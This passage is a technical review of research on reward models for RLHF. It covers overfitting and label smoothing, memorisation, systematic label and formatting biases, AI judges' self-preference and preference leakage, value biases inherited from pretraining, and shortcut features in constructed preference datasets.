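This gives a gap of 1.63 for k = 10 and 3.36 for k = 100. Iterative smoothing therefore keeps the gap finite even when the labels are perfectly consistent, but the limit depends on the training settings and the number of comparisons, not on how much better one response is.

Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. The loss on the true preference probabilities kept falling with iterative smoothing. Ordinary training overfitted, and so did an alternative that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the scores of rarely compared arms. They ran only one random seed, so the bandit results illustrate the theory more than they show how much the method typically helps.

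For their language-model experiments, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and sampled a synthetic label for each HH-RLHF pair from the probabilities it implied, so a label could favour the response with the lower true reward. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, whereas the loss with iterative smoothing continued to fall.

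They next used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy on each reward model, choosing the version with the lowest evaluation loss for each method. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the smoothed ones. Part of this benefit may have come from weaker optimization, because both methods used a KL weight of 0.001, and the same weight restrains the policy more when score gaps are smaller. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, test accuracy hardly fell with ordinary training, but the policies still differed significantly in true reward.

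### Clear-cut pairs and votes among reward models

A network can most easily widen the score gap on pairs with an obvious winner. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps, measured as the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. One pair answered a request for a singer's home address, and the label favoured a refusal over a response that supplied an address. The average gap was 9.16, which corresponds to odds of about 9,500 to 1 in favour of the refusal.

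Wang and colleagues then split the training data into ten groups by average score gap and trained a new reward model on each group. On the group with the largest gaps, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. This model was fairly accurate, but some models trained on groups with smaller gaps were better. The researchers conclude that the model trained on the largest gaps had learned surface patterns, but this is an interpretation of the loss curves, since the experiment did not isolate the features that determined the scores.

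Label smoothing significantly improved the validation performance of the model trained on this group. It also kept the training loss well above zero, but that isn't evidence that smoothing helped, because the smoothed loss cannot fall below 0.325 when s is 0.1.

The ten models' average gaps also helped find wrong labels. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, so the models, on average, scored the response labelled worse higher, even though all ten had trained on that label. To check whether the average gaps were informative, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel validation pairs in groups of 500.

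| Average gap in favour of the labelled winner | GPT-4's agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
| Highest 500 pairs | 95.6% |
| Close to zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% |

Models trained on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels improved the models' performance. Models trained on the next fifth were about 50% accurate, so they learned almost nothing from its labels.

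Voting works only if the models have not memorised the labels. A network that had memorised every training pair would give them all a positive score gap, including the mislabelled ones. Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch, which probably prevented this. Voting also cannot detect an error that is consistent across the dataset, because all ten models would learn it.

On the full dataset, the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined. Models trained with reversed or smoothed labels for the suspect pairs were more stable on validation data that GPT-4 had relabelled. They also made PPO training without a KL penalty steadier. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on 100 harmful prompts, but the gains on 100 ordinary requests were smaller.

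The reward model became certain sooner after its labels were corrected. With the original labels, most of its predicted probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1 by about 10,000 steps. After the researchers reversed the 10% of labels with the lowest average score gaps, this took only about 5,000 steps. Cleaner labels contradict one another less, so they limit the gaps less.

### Regularizing the scores

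Another approach leaves the labels alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, based theirs on an analysis of where the growing gaps come from. A reward model first converts a response into a long list of numbers, h, called its hidden state. The final layer multiplies these by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. The score can therefore be written as

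r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors and ψ is the angle between them. The length of w stayed close to its initial value of 1 during training, so the gaps had to grow through the hidden states. The hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart, with a few pairs far more separated than the rest. On unfamiliar data, the hidden states also had a different range of lengths from those in familiar data. Hong and his co-authors identify this spread as the main source of what they call over-optimization, by which they mean overfitting in the reward model.

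Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty based on the average score of all responses in a training batch:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

The penalty discourages drift, in which all the scores rise or fall together. Wang and colleagues had seen this when they trained for several epochs. Scores rose, but preferred and rejected responses were no better separated. Because batches contain different prompts, the penalty also discourages scores that are high for some prompts and low for others.

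However, the penalty does not give the score gap a finite optimum. If every preferred response scores +10 and every rejected one scores −10, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains each extreme score in proportion to its size, but differentiating their formula shows that it pushes every score in the batch equally, in proportion to the batch average. Their explanation is therefore incomplete, although the hidden states did vary less in length after training with the penalty.

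In controlled experiments, researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the labels and stand in for the true reward. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 examples from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models. Ranking was harder when the responses came from other language models than when only the prompts were new. For one ordinary reward model, the rank correlation with ArmoRM fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The regularized reward models matched ArmoRM best on every combination of familiar and new prompts and responses.

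Results with two other losses support part of the diagnosis. A loss that pushed preferred and rejected scores even further apart did worse than the ordinary loss, and one that stopped widening the gap beyond a fixed limit sometimes did better on new response models. But a third loss, which removed the influence of score size, did worse everywhere, so score size seems to contain useful information.

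Hong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork-Reward and tested it on RM-Bench, which groups its preference pairs by difficulty.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

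The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from just below chance to just above it but lowered accuracy on easy pairs, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The first row comes from a reward model that Skywork's developers had released, so its training may have differed in other ways. The steady trend across the other three rows is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

A small Qwen policy trained on the reward model regularized with λ = 0.001 wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained on the unregularized model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts for length, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. Hong and colleagues report this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a relative improvement of 7%, but the reduction in length is the more substantial result.

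*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values. It tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 but left regularization out of its standard recipe.

Other regularizers target different aspects of overfitting. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty that gives the predicted preference a unique optimum below 100%. This prevents infinite score gaps, but the wrong response can still score higher. *reWordBench* (2025) trains the reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This model lost less accuracy when the researchers altered the test inputs, except on safety questions. An AI judge also preferred the outputs this model selected to those selected by an ordinary reward model.

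### What reward models memorise

A rise in validation loss shows that a reward model has overfitted, but not which pairs it has memorised. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) measured memorisation pair by pair on two datasets with human labels. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 language models. The study's English selection from Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people in India and the United States. One Llama model wrote all the responses in that selection.

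For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept all of a person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to another in the test. The measure is called counterfactual memorization:

memorization = average probability of the correct label when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

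If the 20 models trained on a pair give the labelled winner an average probability of 0.95, and the five not trained on it give 0.60, the pair's memorization score is 0.35. A pair scores close to zero if all the models predict it well or all predict it badly.

To study memorization, the researchers trained the models for three epochs, although one gave the best validation results. The extra training lowered accuracy on unseen pairs from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the training pairs repeated. The researchers used a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, but it did not prevent memorization.

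To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers trained small networks to predict each pair's results from features of the responses and the people. The table gives the average influence of the main features on those predictions.

| Dataset | Feature | Probability when in training | Probability when held out | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Models that wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
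| PRISM | Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Community Alignment | Strength of the preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community Alignment | Characteristics of the person | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Each column comes from a separate analysis, so the last is not the difference between the other two.

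The reward models memorised pairs with a clear winner more than close ones. On PRISM, the stronger a person's preference, the more confidently the models predicted it after training on that pair. When they had not trained on the pair, the strength of the preference made little difference to their confidence except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of the network's capacity, since an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only difficult exceptions.

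This is consistent with a loss that always rewards wider gaps, but does not prove that the loss caused it. The training loss for PRISM also included the strength of each preference, which may have produced part of the effect. The pattern was similar for Community Alignment, whose loss had no such term, but the researchers had to estimate preference strength in that dataset from prompts that several people had answered.

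On PRISM, which language model wrote each response mattered most. The reward models favoured responses from the language models that people generally preferred, presumably by recognising their style. When someone had rejected a response from a popular model, the reward models did much worse than usual on that pair, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it. They had learned a general preference for certain models and memorised the exceptions in their training data.

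In Community Alignment, memorization was especially high for pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this group did not differ from others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. But nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward models never received this information directly, so they must have learned something about the group from its prompts and preferences.

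On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer, more complex responses and responses that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

A smaller experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorization. Each pair was absent from only five of the main training runs, so its individual score is imprecise. The features are associated with memorization, but the researchers did not change them to test whether they cause it.

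All of these labels came from people, and Verhoeven and colleagues leave AI-generated feedback to future work. Some findings are still relevant to synthetic labels. Language models wrote the responses, so a reward model could detect differences between those models regardless of who labelled the pairs. The argument that score gaps grow without limit also applies to any dataset that gives each pair one label and treats it as certain. But the study cannot show how much a reward model would memorise from an AI judge's labels, or whether the memorisation would again be concentrated in the clearest pairs. Recruitment waves have no direct equivalent when a rule supplies the labels.

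Synthetic labels could even lower memorisation scores without making the reward model any better. If the larger model's answer wins every comparison, the reward model could learn to recognise that model's style. It would then predict the labels almost perfectly on both training and held-out pairs, so its memorisation score would be close to zero.

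## Systematic bias in labels and how the reward model absorbs it

A reward model learns whatever its labels consistently favour, so it can learn the wrong thing even if it doesn't memorise its pairs and averages out random errors. If two responses are equally good and only one contains a list, an unbiased labeller picks each half the time, and random flips don't change that. A labeller with a slight preference for lists might pick the one with the list 53% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, chance typically moves the share by about 5 percentage points, enough to hide the preference. In 10,000, it moves the share by only half a point, so the 3-point preference is clear. Adding labels to cancel random errors therefore makes the reward model learn a systematic bias more reliably.

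### How a small tilt becomes a standing bonus

Under the Bradley–Terry model, moving the preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 changes the score gap by

log(0.53/0.47) − log(0.50/0.50) = 0.12

A shift of 0.12 hardly matters in a single pair, but it becomes important when it repeats across pairs. Pairs differ in their facts, reasoning and tone, so much of what the network learns from one pair does not carry over to the next. If lists have a slight advantage in every pair, though, training on each pair moves the weights that respond to lists in the same direction. The network can then lower its loss across a whole class of prompts by adding about 0.12 to the score of any response with a list, regardless of the response's content.

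This bonus reverses the order of two responses only when the better one leads by less than 0.12, so unbiased labellers would prefer it less than 53% of the time. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore hardly changes, and may even rise slightly because the same biased labeller judged those pairs. But a policy can get the bonus on every prompt by adding a list. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would produce a response with a list 3.3 times as often as an equally good version without one, if both were equally likely at the start.

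The figures of 0.50 and 0.53 come from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which is about human labellers. It suggests that stressful work or distressing material may change what raters prefer, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of a preference by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 0.03.

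This shift remains in the average even if the raters work independently. Correlation between them causes a separate problem, because it reduces the amount of independent information in their labels:

effective number of raters = N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group that shares working conditions, and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. The average shift is still 3 points, but it is harder to measure. These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements from preference raters, and most of their evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation.

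The argument applies more directly to AI judges. When one judge labels a whole dataset, its biases affect every label and no other labeller offsets them. In the formula, this is a single group with a correlation of 1, so the effective number of raters is one, however many labels the judge produces.

### Formatting bias, from the labels to the policy

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) followed this kind of bias through every stage of training, starting with a comparison of preferred and rejected responses in four datasets. Both GPT-4 and human labellers tended to favour longer responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and unlike the human labellers, it also favoured emojis and links. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, preferred responses averaged 325 words and rejected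 ones 239. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the averages were 192 and 160.

These differences do not prove bias, because better models may also use more formatting. The researchers therefore took responses from seven open models and removed one feature at a time, which gave them 200 pairs per feature, with the two responses in each pair otherwise identical. The table shows how often each judge or reward model favoured the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge or reward model would score about 50%.

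| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

(A separate breakdown of wins and ties implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists.)

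The win rates measure how consistent a preference is, but are a poor measure of its size. FsfairX and ArmoRM give each response a score and almost never produce a tie, so a fixed bonus of 0.12, or even 0.01, would win every one of these pairs. A small preference may explain FsfairX's results for exclamation marks. In its training data, 15.4% of preferred responses and 15.9% of rejected ones contained exclamation marks, yet it favoured the version without them in 71.5% of the test pairs. GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie and did so in 19% of the bold pairs, but it chose the plain version in only 1%.

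Formatting can also outweigh content. In two examples, GPT-4 preferred response B to response A, then preferred A after the researchers reformatted it without changing its wording. The researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often such reversals happen.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference. They started with UltraFeedback pairs, deleted all those with bold text or lists, added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of a response beat the plain one, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the mixture.

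| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold win rate after adding bold pairs | List win rate after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A few hundred examples were enough to raise the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences between the last few list results may be chance, but the jump from 51% is not. Two features of the design probably made the bias easy to learn. The two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. The researchers had also deleted all other formatted responses, so no other pair contradicted the bias.

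They then trained policies using a reward model with both biases, starting from a Llama model that rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, the reward model labelled all the responses in one round. Iterative DPO used the same number of prompts over three rounds, with new responses from the updated policy each time. The last two rows describe public models that other teams trained from the same starting point with their own reward models.

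| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with a list | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Public model, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Public model, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

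Iterative DPO and PPO increased bold text far more than offline DPO did. Both repeatedly score the policy's latest responses, so once formatting becomes more common, the reward model can reinforce it more often. The iterative DPO model used about as much formatting after its first round, which covered a third of the prompts, as the offline DPO model did after training on all of them.

The public models' developers had not planted any bias, yet one model used bold text more than any of the deliberately biased policies did, and the other used lists more. Ordinary preference data can evidently have effects similar in size to those of planted bias.

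AlpacaEval win rates roughly doubled or tripled, while GSM8K scores changed by less than four points in either direction among the deliberately biased policies. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect its GPT-4 judge's preference for bold text and lists, which the benchmark's length adjustment does not correct for. But the contrast with GSM8K does not prove that the policies improved only in appearance, because training on general chat need not improve mathematics.

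Best-of-N had a smaller effect. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These responses came from a different Llama model that already used a lot of formatting.

Deleting formatted pairs from the training data did not solve the problem. The reward model trained without them still favoured bold text in 57.5% of the test pairs. The remaining bias may be chance, since 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50% and another model trained on similarly filtered data scored 49.0%. However, DPO with the first model still made bold text and lists more common. The policy's more thorough answers may also have been more heavily formatted, in which case selecting for quality would increase formatting even if the reward model gave no bonus for it.

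The drawback of filtering is clearer. Filtering removed 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model was 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate in each category of RewardBench. Adding a penalty that separates formatting from quality reduced the bias and lowered accuracy much less.

The judges and reward models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may have different formatting preferences. But OpenAI found in 2026 that a reward signal had favoured mentions of goblins, so consistent preferences for surface features had not disappeared. Research on newer judges has concentrated on the broader question of whether a judge favours the style of particular models, especially its own.

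### Whether AI judges favour their own writing

A judge that often picks its own responses may be biased, or its responses may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate these explanations. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 responses on criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy. The same nine models then judged all the responses. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

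judge's score = judge's usual level + slope × human score + self bonus + family bonus

The self bonus applies when a judge scores its own response, and the family bonus applies when it scores a response from another model in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a positive bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B gave itself a negative one. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

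These bonuses were small, at around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. That is still comparable to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of them ranks higher. The method assumes that judges and people otherwise have similar tastes. If a judge likes and writes in a style that people don't care about, the regression will show a self bonus. Judges and people did share a taste for longer responses, and the association between length and judges' scores practically disappeared once the researchers controlled for human ratings.

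A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. Many earlier studies counted how often a judge voted for its own response when the other response was better. But a judge that fails a hard question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and if it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the vote changed.

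Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of 89.6% of the judges' apparent self-preference persisted when the wrong answer came from another model, so authorship did not cause that share. After subtracting this share, about half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this preference grew steadily with the size of the judge in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The largest model had only 50 wrong answers to test, and most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

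Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 mostly newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each model's responses to 100 prompts. The researchers then paired responses whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model judged pairs containing one of its own responses, in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose its own response both times. The researchers subtracted from this win rate the rate at which the same judge chose a designated response in comparable pairs written by other models.

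| Judge | Chose its own response | Baseline with other models' responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

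Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three had differences too small to distinguish from chance. AI judges therefore do not generally favour their own responses, and a judge's reputation for quality does not indicate whether it will favour its own or other models' responses.

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it does so only if the judge's own writing is typical. A judge that both likes and writes long answers will choose its own responses more often than the baseline, even if it would like the same text from any author. The results therefore combine a preference for the judge's own text as such with a preference for the style it is written in. This distinction matters less for preference labels, because they favour the same responses in both cases.

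Studies of other kinds of judging also found differences between model families. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges applied written criteria to responses from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The smallest Gemma judge overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves. Bias was comparatively low on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every multimodal judge it tested. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve scores for one model's bias towards another were positive.

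### How a judge's taste reaches another model

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model to imitate each set, then used the same three models to judge the students against one another. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from the judge it imitated exceeds its average win rate across that judge and one other. If the first judge gives the student a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

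With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger Qwen student showed a similar pattern. Both large effects involve Gemini, so the result depends on which judges the researchers compare. In further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students, they varied the connection between the judge and the training data.

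| Connection between the judge and the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them, for new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled preference pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |

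The last row is the most relevant to reward models because the student generated both responses itself and the judge supplied only the labels. The student still picked up some of the judge's preferences, but the effect was much weaker than when it imitated the judge's writing, and these figures have no error bars. In the imitation experiments, leakage rose with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

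The judges apparently did not need to recognise their students' responses to favour them. When asked to identify a student's responses, they did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the responses contained distinctive features. To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove style, formatting or wording cues, and replaced the Gemini 1.5 judge with Gemini 2.0. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without style cues and 9.8% without formatting cues. For the Llama and Gemini students, removing either kind of cue lowered the score less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

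This is some evidence that judges newer than those in Zhang and colleagues' study still respond to formatting. It also connects self-preference with the simpler biases, because part of a judge's apparent preference for a model's responses is a preference for features that a reward model can detect directly. A reward model trained on such labels can reward responses that resemble the judge's preferred style without any information about who wrote them.

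### Biases that come from the pretrained network

Labels cannot explain every preference in a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the tendency to rank longer responses higher persisted when the labels were random. Some preferences may come from the pretrained language model the reward model is built on.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* using ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers classified the words using lists psychologists had developed for two broad kinds of values: "agency", which covers individual achievement (such as freedom and success), and "communion", which covers relationships (such as love and family).

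Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. These differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Gemma-based models had, on average, five communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring words for positive prompts, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

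The same division appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training, in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. The log-ratio of two language models' probabilities can also serve as an implicit reward, as it does in DPO. In all 21 combinations of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the difference generally grew with model size.

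Public reward models may differ in their training data as well as their starting networks, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They used the same settings and preference pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Any difference between the resulting reward models therefore had to come from the starting networks. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference was widest at the beginning, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

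To test whether more data would remove it, they trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The difference shrank as the data grew, and it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely overcome it. The source of the pairs made little difference. Two other cases were more stubborn:

- A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its difference from the Llama model persisted at 106,000 pairs.
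- Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a regularizer to preserve the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too.

The figure of 100,000 is specific to this experiment. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, so training the whole network might remove the bias with fewer pairs. They tested mainly one-word answers and did not train policies to see how much the differences would affect longer responses.

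One likely reason these pretrained preferences persist is that few preference pairs involve a choice between values such as freedom and love. The loss corrects only preferences that affect the network's predictions on the training pairs, and leaves the others largely as pretraining set them. The formatting experiment is consistent with this. After Zhang and colleagues removed all other formatted responses, a few hundred pairs were enough to determine how the reward model treated lists.

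Pretraining is therefore a source of bias in addition to the labels. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same labels had different values when they were built on different networks. Zhang and colleagues changed under 1% of the labels, without changing the network, and found different formatting preferences. With synthetic labels, the two sources may also reinforce each other. If the AI judge and the reward model come from the same model family, the judge's labels may contain preferences that the reward model already has, and adding more of these labels would then strengthen the inherited bias instead of reducing it.

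## Constructed datasets whose labels can be predicted from the wrong feature

If the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset differ consistently in something besides quality, that difference can predict the labels even when every label is correct.

Suppose a developer has a strong model, A, and a weak model, B, answer the same 1,000 prompts. A's answer is better every time and the developer labels it as preferred, so none of the labels is wrong. But A also begins every answer by restating the question, and B never does. A reward model can now fit the data perfectly either by judging quality or by rewarding any answer that restates the question. Recognising the author in this way gives 100% accuracy on the training pairs and on new pairs from A and B. The difference appears only on other kinds of pairs:

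| Test pairs | Accuracy from judging quality | Accuracy from recognising the author |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from A and B, with A's better | 100% | 100% |
| Two answers from A, one better than the other | 100% | 50% (a guess) |
| A good answer from B and a bad one from A | 100% | 0% |

A reward model can lower the loss equally well by learning quality or a shortcut that predicts the same labels, so it tends to learn the easier one. A habitual way of opening a response is usually easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning. Once the shortcut has widened the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, the gradient is small, so the model learns little about quality.

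Wrong labels increase the advantage of recognising the author over judging quality. If GPT-4o was always right when it relabelled the larger-model rule's pairs, a reward model that judged quality perfectly would match 80.5% of the rule's labels, while one that recognised the author would match all of them. Adding pairs in which one model wrote both answers makes this shortcut less accurate. If such pairs make up a share m of the data, recognising the author predicts a share 1 − m/2 of the labels, or 80% when m is 0.4.

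Real models differ in many habits at once, so a developer cannot just remove the one that predicts the label. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models recognise popular models' styles even in human-labelled data. Irrelevant features can cause similar problems in simulated robot tasks.

### Preference pairs from several models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared preference pairs written by one model with pairs written by several. They fine-tuned each of six models, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 safety prompts in several ways and trained every model on each resulting dataset with DPO.

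In the safety test, the trained models responded to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table averages the results over the six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the original dataset | The policy's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
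| GPT-4o's | The policy's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | The policy's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| Best of six similar models, chosen by a reward model | Worst of the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Best of eleven models, chosen by a reward model | Worst of the same eleven | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Original pair with its human label | Original pair with its human label | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best of the policy's own, chosen by a reward model | Worst of the policy's own | 14.3% | 1–29% |

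In the first three rows, the policy's own response is always the rejected one, so recognising its style is enough to predict every label. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's responses were preferred, but stayed fairly high and fell slowly when all the responses were the policy's own.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's responses close to 1 and nearly all of the policy's close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when the policy had written both the preferred and the rejected responses. Across all the models and constructed datasets, attack rates were lowest when the two kinds of response were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are very hard to separate may have inconsistent labels or hardly differ in safety.

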